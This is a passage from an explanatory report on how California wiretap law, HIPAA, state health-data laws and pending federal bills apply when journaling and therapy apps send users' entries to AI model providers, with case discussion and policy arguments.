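Section 631's ban on helping others eavesdrop matters most to an app operator. The operator can't eavesdrop on its own conversation with a user, but it can be liable for helping a model provider do so.

The federal law is much less useful to the woman because the operator is a party to the exchange and has agreed to send her entry on. She would have to rely on the exception for interceptions made to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as invasion of privacy). Patients suing hospitals over advertising pixels have argued under this exception that the hospital's purpose was to disclose health information in breach of HIPAA. Judges have disagreed about whether this argument works. The exception fits an ordinary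 model API call badly because the call's purpose is to generate a reply, and a developer who restores the wrong API key by accident has no criminal purpose.

### Tool or eavesdropper?

Two California cases explain most of the argument about vendors. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man taped his own phone call, and the court held that a party to a call can't eavesdrop on it. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman had someone listen on a second handset while she talked to her husband, and the California Supreme Court held that the listener could be liable. A software vendor that receives a conversation can be compared to the tape recorder in *Rogers* or the listener in *Ribas*.

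Some federal judges compare the vendor to a tape recorder unless it uses the data for itself. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), about a weight-loss app, the vendor recorded what visitors did on the site and stored the recordings for Noom to analyse. The judge treated the vendor as an extension of Noom, so lawyers call this the extension test.

*Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023) set a lower bar. Florentino Javier answered questions about his medical history to get a life insurance quote while another company's software recorded the session. The judge asked only whether that company had the "capability" to use the data for its own benefit, "regardless of whether or not it actually did so" (quoted in Goodwin, 2025).

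In *Ambriz v. Google*, Judge Rita Lin applied the capability test to AI. Google sold businesses such as Verizon and Hulu a service that answered customers' calls with a virtual agent, transcribed their conversations with human staff and suggested replies to the staff. Lin dismissed the case in June 2024 but let an amended version proceed in February 2025, according to Law360's *Ambriz v. Google, LLC*. Google had called its product the modern equivalent of a tape recorder. Lin refused to read a requirement of actual use into every clause of section 631, as FBT Gibbons, a law firm, explains. One clause already forbids using what was learned, so a separate ban on reading messages would add little if it also required use.

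Two more judges in California chose the capability test later that year. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, an outside company's AI assistant had handled a customer's phone call to Domino's. The other case, *Valencia v. Invoca*, concerned software that analysed callers' conversations and mood for Invoca's business clients (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026, *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*). The customers in both cases also alleged that the vendor had actually used the data for itself.

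These rulings all came at the start of a case, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. A vendor can still win on the evidence later. According to California Courts Newsroom's *Novel Privacy Ruling Could Narrow Scope of 'Wiretapping' Statute* (2026), a federal judge ruled for the pizza chain Papa John's and its call-centre company, Cognizant, without a trial.

The capability test is too broad. Almost any cloud company is technically able to misuse the data it handles, so applying the test strictly would make most outside suppliers eavesdroppers. But under the extension test, the plaintiff must allege what a company does with her words inside its own systems before she has seen any of its documents.

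### What the contract changes

The table shows how both tests apply to a model provider if the user hasn't consented and the other elements of section 631 are met.

| What the contract allows the provider to do | Extension test | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and then discard the text, with no training | Tool | Probably a tool, unless technical ability is enough |
| Keep a 30-day log that staff may read to detect misuse, with no training | Probably a tool, unless safety review counts as the provider's own use | Plausibly an eavesdropper |
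| Use flagged entries to improve the provider's own safety systems | Probably an eavesdropper | Eavesdropper |
| Train on entries because the operator opted in | Eavesdropper | Eavesdropper |

Much depends on what "capability" means. OpenAI promises not to train on API customers' data unless they opt in, and it could argue that this promise makes it incapable of using the entries. The woman's lawyer could answer that OpenAI is still capable, because it needs only the operator's permission and she has no say in that. Both companies would be safer with a clause that ruled out training altogether than with one the operator can switch off in its settings.

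The safety logs are harder to defend because the contract gives the provider a right to keep and read entries to enforce its own policies. As under Washington's health data law, the provider could more easily justify looking for a stolen API key than reading an entry about stockpiled tablets.

Zero data retention (ZDR) would help more under section 632, which forbids recording, than under section 631, which forbids reading, because the provider still reads the entry before deleting it.

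### The verdict against Meta

The closest case to reach a jury concerns Flo, the period tracker that settled with the FTC in 2021. New users had to complete a survey whose questions included whether they wanted to get pregnant and when their last period had started. Flo had built Meta's analytics code into the app, and the code sent the answers to Meta. Google and the analytics company Flurry settled before the trial, and Flo settled during it. On 1 August 2025, the jury unanimously found that Meta had violated section 632. The jury didn't consider section 631, because the judge had refused to let that claim proceed as a class action.

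In *Frasco v. Flo Health, Inc.* (2025), Judge James Donato of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to overturn the verdict against Meta. Meta argued that it received only a "secondhand" repetition of what users told Flo. Donato disagreed because Meta's code ran on users' phones and recorded each answer as they tapped "Next". He also rejected the argument that software isn't a "device" and added that the phone would count as one anyway.

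Finally, Meta argued that it lacked intent, because Flo had chosen which events to send and Meta had repeatedly told developers not to send it health information. Donato pointed to evidence that Meta's managers had known of the risk for years, that the company profited from the data, and that it could have cut off health apps. OpenAI's standard API contract is similarly based on the assumption that any sensitive data it receives will be unexpected. OpenAI would have difficulty defending that assumption in court because it also offers special terms to healthcare customers, although it doesn't sell advertising based on API prompts.

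Meta's damages are still undecided. Users asked for $5,000 each, and their lawyer told Donato there could be 1.6 million claimants, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025). That would come to $8 billion. In August 2026, Dinzeo and Swift (2026) gave a lower potential cost in *Meta's litigation bill mounts; next legal hit could reach $6 billion*. Meta has said it plans to appeal (Grande, 2025, *Meta Set To Appeal Flo Privacy Verdict As Users Seek Billions*).

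The other three companies agreed to pay a total of $59.5 million. Donato said in late October 2026 that he would approve those settlements, but he cut the lawyers' $19 million fee request by 5%, according to Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*. A jury verdict doesn't bind other courts, so a decision on appeal would matter more to model providers than the verdict.

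### How an app operator or model provider would reply

The best defence for version A is probably that nobody intercepted anything in transit. The woman sends her entry to the operator's server. After it arrives, the operator's software writes a new message, the prompt, and addresses it to the model provider. Because the prompt is addressed to the provider, the provider doesn't intercept it by receiving it.

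A customer sued Express Scripts, an online pharmacy that used Meta's pixel, alleging that Meta learned what he had sent before the pharmacy did. In June 2026 a judge found this enough for the case to continue (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Express Scripts Loses Bid to Dismiss Meta Pixel Wiretap Suit*). In Version A, by contrast, the provider always learns the contents after the operator does. An app that calls an outside company directly from the phone, as the coaching app Rocky does for speech, would have a weaker defence. The usual security advice to send everything through the operator's own server therefore also helps against wiretap claims.

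This defence might fail. The woman could argue that the entry and the reply form a single exchange, which the app can't complete without the provider. Section 631 also covers messages that are being sent or received, and the operator may pass her entry on within a fraction of a second.

The provider could also argue that it is a party to the conversation because its model writes the replies. But the judge let the claim against ConverseNow proceed even though its assistant spoke directly to the Domino's customer.

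Consent would defeat the claim more reliably. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss a suit over ChatGPT prompts, arguing that the user had accepted its terms and privacy policy. OpenAI can make that argument more easily about its own chatbot than about a journal whose users have never seen its terms. At an earlier stage of the *Javier* case, a federal appeals court held in 2022 that consent under section 631 must come before the recording. Version A's operator should therefore show users a screen naming the provider before the first entry leaves its server. It doesn't need Ben's consent, because he isn't a party to the journal.

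The operator could also argue that a written entry isn't a "confidential communication" under section 632, since anyone who types into an app expects it to save what they write. But a user may expect only the operator to save it, particularly if the operator has promised her privacy.

In federal court, a defendant can also argue that the plaintiff suffered no real harm. *The Collapse of Capability Theory*, a law journal comment, describes *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025) as a check on the capability test. In that case, the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that a woman couldn't sue over the tracking of her visit to a pet supply website. The ruling may not help version A much, because a diary about a relapse is far more sensitive than a record of somebody browsing for pet food.

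### The AI rulings of 2026

No court appears to have decided yet whether an app operator's language model provider eavesdropped on the app's users. The closest ruling concerns Otter.ai, whose software joins online meetings and transcribes them. Otter was sued by people who had attended such meetings but had no Otter account. It replied that it was only providing a service to the account holder. On 13 August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee let the main California and federal wiretap claims proceed but dismissed the computer-hacking claims and some others (MLex, 2026, *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed*). According to the law firm Baird Holm, Otter's defence failed at this stage because the plaintiffs plausibly alleged that it kept the conversations and used them for its own business, including to develop its models. A model provider whose contract bars it from training on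 user data could argue that its case differs on that point.

*Lisota v. Heartland Dental* went the other way in January 2026. A patient had called a dental clinic whose telephone supplier, RingCentral, used AI to transcribe and analyse calls. She sued only under the federal law, which exempts a communications provider acting in the ordinary course of its business. Farley and Saladrigas report that the Illinois judge found AI analysis essential to the service RingCentral sold. Cahoy notes that the judge also found refining the AI with call data at least incidental to that service, so the exemption covered it too. The patient has since filed an amended complaint. It isn't clear that a model provider could use the exemption, because it would first have to show that it provides a communication service. The exemption also doesn't apply to claims under the California law.

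Suits over companies' own chatbots and assistants are at an early stage. A California judge dismissed a claim that Google used its Gemini assistant to spy on users' email, chats and video calls, but allowed the plaintiffs to try again with more specific allegations (Law360, *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*). In another suit, two ChatGPT users accuse OpenAI of letting "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). If a court accepts that theory, outside reviewers who read API logs could face similar claims.

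### AI note-taking in clinics

Clinics increasingly use "AI scribes", which record an appointment and draft the doctor's notes. Jose Saucedo had an appointment at a Sharp HealthCare clinic in San Diego in July 2025 and learned from his medical notes that software from the company Abridge had recorded it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. He sued Sharp that November. He also alleges that the notes falsely said patients had consented, according to *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025). Sharp declined to comment.

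In April 2026, patients brought a similar suit against Sutter Health and MemorialCare, which also use Abridge (TechTarget, *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use*). These are allegations. The plaintiffs' claims are in some ways stronger than the journal user's would be, because a patient talking to a doctor may not know that software is listening, whereas the journal user knows that her app is replying to her.

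The suits also show that version B's paperwork can leave out a consent the clinic needs. HIPAA lets a clinic send a patient's words to a vendor under a business associate agreement (BAA), often without asking her. But a BAA is a contract between companies, and California's wiretap law requires consent from the people in the conversation. If Dr Hale recorded a session with an AI scribe, the clinic would need the woman's consent whatever contracts it had signed. If Ben came to the appointment and spoke, it would need his consent too.

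### California's attempt to narrow the law

Businesses have asked California's legislature to stop these suits. According to the law firm Fenwick, the first version of SB 690, a bill introduced in March 2025, would have exempted any "commercial business purpose" and so ended private suits under sections 631 and 632 over ordinary commercial software. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2026) judged this "too blunt" because it could protect companies that had seriously violated people's privacy.

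The legislature then passed a much smaller change with no votes against it, which became law on 30 September 2026. The law concerns "pen registers", devices that record which numbers a telephone dials but not what anyone says. Lawyers had used the ban on these devices to sue websites that collect details such as IP addresses. According to CalMatters' *SB 690* (2026), only the attorney general can now bring those claims over websites and apps, and the limit also applies to pending claims in suits filed up to two years before the law takes effect.

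Goodwin's *California Curbs CIPA "Pen Register" Suits* (2026) notes that sections 631 and 632 are unchanged. An operator that sends only technical data to an analytics company has gained some protection from private suits, but Version A's operator sends the words of the journal, so its Californian users can still sue.

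## Arguments over whether current law is enough

A Californian who uses version A to write about a relapse may have a $5,000 claim under the state's 1967 wiretap law. If a Nevadan writes the same sentence, only the state attorney general can enforce Nevada's health data law. If a clinic supplies the app, HIPAA covers both disclosures. Hardly anyone would design the law this way, but people who study, sell or regulate these apps disagree about how much these differences matter and what should change.

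### Promises and contracts

Supporters of relying on existing law argue that it adapts to new technology. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue a company that breaks a privacy promise, even if Congress did not foresee language models. Standard API contracts already bar OpenAI and Anthropic from training on users' entries without permission. Apple's rule on outside AI needed no legislation, and Daniel Reid Cahn, whose company makes the chatbot Ash, told Healthcare Brew that the rule had prompted many AI companies' recent disclosures.

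Stricter rules could also leave some people without help they can't get elsewhere. Georgiou and colleagues, who want more regulation, acknowledge that therapy apps promise to reduce barriers such as price, limited insurance and office hours. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, told Congress that "well-designed, purpose-built" tools could help patients who would otherwise struggle to get mental healthcare, according to Healthcare Dive. A start-up that had to negotiate a HIPAA-style contract before it had any users might charge more or never launch.

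But these protections depend on decisions the woman can't see. An operator that promises little has few promises to break, and she isn't a party to its contract with OpenAI. Few of the apps that Georgiou and colleagues studied name their AI provider. The researchers don't treat these omissions as evidence of deliberate misconduct, because developers often reuse policy text or add other companies' code without checking it. But they conclude that disclosures must be mandatory to be meaningful. Carelessness is a good reason to agree, because an honest operator with a copied privacy policy still sends her entry to a company she has never heard of.

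### Protection that follows the data

In the Petrie-Flom Center's *A New Bill Would Extend Health Privacy Law to Your Phone*, Gary Hsuanyu Liu, who studies health data governance, writes that HIPAA protects the prescription list a pharmacy keeps, but not the same list in the discount app where the customer found a coupon. A law that followed the data would base protection on the kind of information rather than on who holds it. The entry about venlafaxine would then have similar protection in versions A and B.

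In April 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) wrote to the leaders of three congressional groups on AI and digital health. It asked Congress to limit how much data mental health chatbots collect and how long they keep it, to require clear consent and safeguards against unauthorised sharing, and to bar chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental health conditions without regulatory review. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Healthcare Brew that many users may not know that HIPAA doesn't cover language models outside the healthcare system. He thinks chatbots in their current form probably bring more risks than benefits.

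Some of the AMA's members could lose work to these apps, so its request to restrict treatment by apps deserves more suspicion than its requests about privacy. The AMA also wants developers to monitor safety continuously and report harmful incidents, which requires some record of what users wrote and so conflicts with its request for limits on data retention. Congress would have to decide which records an operator may keep, and for how long.

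A more basic objection is that HIPAA generally lets a clinic disclose a patient's records for treatment, payment and its own operations without her consent. In version B, a business associate agreement lets the operator send her entry to OpenAI. If Congress extended the same rules to version A, her words would still go to OpenAI, and she still might not learn its name. Each company that holds the entry would have legal duties, which would benefit her, but the entry would be no more secret.

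It's also hard to say what counts as health data. The original version of the bill that Liu discusses covers identifiable information that relates to a person's "past, present, or future physical or mental health". If someone wrote about a relapse in a shopping-list app, the app's operator would then hold health data. Liu expects cautious regulators to give a fertility log and a step count the same default protection, and has argued that a company's duties should increase with how much the data reveal. A diary would rank near the top of any such scale. But an operator would have to analyse every entry to apply the scale to each one, so a rule based on the app's purpose would probably work better.

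### Duties that don't depend on consent

Even strict privacy laws often let a company do what the user has agreed to. Daniel Solove, a privacy law professor, argued in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that people can't protect their privacy through consent, partly because they deal with too many companies and can't foresee how their data will be combined. In the journal example, the woman agrees on her first evening to let the operator send a profile that doesn't exist yet, drawn from entries she hasn't written. The operator may not be able to answer her questions about what happens to it. One expert told Healthcare Brew that companies building on another firm's model can't always explain how that firm handles data.

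Some scholars would regulate how companies behave after users consent. Jack Balkin of Yale Law School has proposed treating companies that hold personal data as "information fiduciaries", with duties similar to those doctors and lawyers owe their clients. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog propose barring companies from using people's data against their best interests. Georgiou and colleagues want therapy apps to give users protections closer to the confidentiality they would expect from a licensed therapist. They suggest standard privacy audits and enforceable limits on data collection.

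A duty of loyalty would rule out some things that consent allows. The operator probably couldn't let a provider train on the woman's entries in exchange for a discount, even if she had ticked a box agreeing to it, because it would be profiting from a risk that she bears. It couldn't use news of a relapse to time an offer for a more expensive subscription. If it sent three weeks of entries along with the entry "slept badly", it would have to show that they improved the reply. The extra programming needed to leave them out would not be an excuse. It could still send the entry itself to a model, since that is the service she wants.

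Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that directors already owe shareholders duties that may conflict with users' interests. Their main example was Facebook, which makes its money from advertising. The conflict is milder for a journaling app funded by subscriptions, although the operator still has an interest in keeping the user subscribed. It is less clear what loyalty would require of the model provider, which works for the operator and doesn't know the user's name.

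Monitoring for suicide risk and misuse is hard to reconcile with a duty of confidentiality. Therapists can generally break confidence when a patient is in serious danger, and since *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), many states have required or allowed them to act on threats against other people. But a therapist applies these exceptions to one patient after hearing something alarming, whereas a model provider's classifier checks every user's text to find anything alarming. An exception broad enough to allow that would cover everything users write.

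A workable duty could divide monitoring between the app's operator and the model provider. The operator knows who the user is and can show her a helpline, so it should look for suicide risk. The provider can't contact her, so it could look only for misuse, such as a thief using the operator's API key, and might not need the full text to do so. This would make the provider's exception much narrower, but would weaken detection by an unknown amount.

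### Senator Cassidy's bill

Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican and physician, introduced the Health Information Privacy Reform Act in November 2025. The Senate health committee, which he chairs, rewrote the bill and approved it 22–0 on 30 July 2026. Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026), Sahha and Liu describe the provisions in the table.

| What the committee's version would do | Effect on version A |
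|---|---|
| Order HHS to write privacy, security and breach rules at least as protective as HIPAA's | The operator and the model provider would have federal health privacy duties |
| Bar companies from keeping data longer than reasonably necessary, with exceptions such as fraud prevention | A provider would have to justify storing flagged entries for two years |
| Let people see, correct, move and delete their data | The operator would have 30 days to delete her journal, whichever state she lives in |
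| Order HHS to apply the minimum-necessary standard to data used to "operate" AI models | The operator might have to leave old entries out of prompts |
| Require at least HIPAA's "expert determination" standard for de-identification | Removing HIPAA's 18 identifiers wouldn't be enough |
| Bar transfers to government without a warrant, subpoena or similar order | Police couldn't buy entries or get them just by asking |

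The bill might also require her written permission for each operator's use of an outside model. Alston & Bird report that it would require written authorisation for any "sale, license, transfer, or marketing" of health information, and sending a prompt could count as a transfer. Liu mentions only selling and marketing. A narrower reading that excludes such prompts seems more likely, because the bill recognises service providers that process data for another company and calls for separate standards for them.

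The original text of the U.S. Senate's *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* (2025) may leave another gap because it excludes HIPAA business associates from its definitions of both "regulated entity" and "service provider". Companies that also handle clinics' data could try to argue, as under Nevada's law, that the bill doesn't cover version A. Congress could prevent this by excluding only the data HIPAA already covers.

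Users couldn't sue under the bill, since only HHS and the FTC would enforce it. But it would leave stricter state laws in place, so a user in Washington could still sue under that state's law.

If the president signed Cassidy's bill on 31 December 2026, HHS would have until the end of 2027 to write the AI rule and until the middle of 2028 to write the main rules. Liu thinks rulemaking is the stage most likely to fail. HHS issued a rule protecting reproductive health records in April 2024, and a federal judge in Texas struck it down 14 months later. The bill would give HHS clearer authority than it had then. However, it would also direct HHS to permit uses that match people's "reasonable expectations", and it is disputed whether people expect an AI journal to send their entries to another company.

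The warning about HIPAA that the committee removed would have taken effect a year after enactment, with no new rules needed, and come with a right to opt out. But the woman wouldn't have learned from it which company's model processed her entries.

The bill reached the Senate calendar on 4 August, and the International Foundation of Employee Benefit Plans' *U.S. Legislative Tracker* lists no later action. *Senate passes healthcare cybersecurity bill* (Greig, 2026) reports that the Senate passed another of Cassidy's bills by unanimous consent about two months later. The Senate can therefore act quickly on health data when nobody objects. The privacy bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

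Cassidy won't be in the Senate to reintroduce the bill. On 3 November he congratulated Louisiana's new senator-elect, Letlow, in a post reproduced on Votewiser's *Bill Cassidy LA Republican Senator*. Maggie Hassan, the Democrat who cosponsored the bill, could reintroduce it, and her party will control the Senate. The unanimous committee vote makes a new version plausible, but it would have to start again in committee.

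### Other bills in Congress

House Republicans have proposed a general privacy law, the SECURE Data Act. At a hearing in June 2026, supporters argued that companies needed one national standard because 22 states had passed privacy laws, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce said small businesses struggled with the differences between state laws. Many business groups want to replace the present arrangement with something simpler.

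Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill* reports that the bill's backers call it a sensible extension of the state laws, while opponents call it a weak framework that favours companies. Consent was also disputed, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). The bill might affect version A most by removing existing protections. If it overrode Washington's health data law, the operator could stop asking for separate consents there, and the woman could lose her right to sue.

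The bill is unlikely to get that far. By late September, experts already thought a federal privacy law very unlikely this year (Quinlan, 2026, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*). The bill would also lapse in January, when Republicans lose control of the House.

The federal CHATBOT Act would do less to protect an adult's journal. The dispute over it concerns families. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) sets out the objections of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The bill faces the same January deadline.

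The next Congress may be more willing to regulate. Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) finds it unclear what form AI legislation will take. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected speaker, hasn't ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own authority. *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* (Marwick, 2026) urges lawmakers to pass a comprehensive privacy law. Such a bill would usually need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature.

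Investigations could come sooner, since incoming committee leaders have promised to examine AI companies. A congressional subpoena could produce the contracts and retention settings that outside researchers can't see. State legislatures may also act first. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year.

### A privilege for conversations with AI

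Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has proposed an "AI privilege" like the one for conversations with doctors and lawyers. Business Insider reported that he raised it in an interview with The Atlantic about Thrive AI Health, a health-coaching venture. He raised it again on a podcast in July 2025, pointing out that young people use ChatGPT as a therapist and that a court could force OpenAI to produce those conversations (The Daily Star's *ChatGPT chats lack legal protection, warns Sam Altman*). OpenAI says in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that it is asking policymakers for this protection.

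If the privilege covered apps built on the API, Ben's lawyer couldn't use a custody case to force the woman or the operator to hand over her journal. But the privilege wouldn't stop the operator from sending her entries to OpenAI, limit how long OpenAI kept them, or protect them from theft.

A legal privilege for AI conversations would also benefit OpenAI, which proposed it. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* notes that courts can order disclosure when the provider itself is being sued, as in the New York Times case. A broad enough privilege might have kept the 20 million conversations from the publishers, leaving courts with less evidence against OpenAI. Critics also argue that privileges usually protect defined professional relationships, in which the professional has duties of confidentiality and answers to an institution for breaking them.

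OpenAI wants the proposed privilege to have exceptions, including one for automated monitoring. That isn't unreasonable, given the exceptions for therapists. But in *Heppner*, the disclosure terms in Anthropic's policy counted against confidentiality, so a law creating the privilege would need to state that safety monitoring doesn't cancel it.

The privilege is still a proposal. Federal courts could recognise one without Congress, as the Supreme Court did for psychotherapists in *Jaffee*, but *Heppner* suggests they are unlikely to.

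Peter Swire, a privacy law scholar, suggests a narrower privilege in Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch*. He could imagine one in "limited circumstances", where a chatbot clearly announces that it is acting as a doctor or lawyer, but calls protecting every chat a "very different proposal". Version A probably wouldn't qualify, because it presents itself as a journal. The Illinois and Nevada laws on AI therapy also give its operator good reason not to announce that the app is acting as a therapist.
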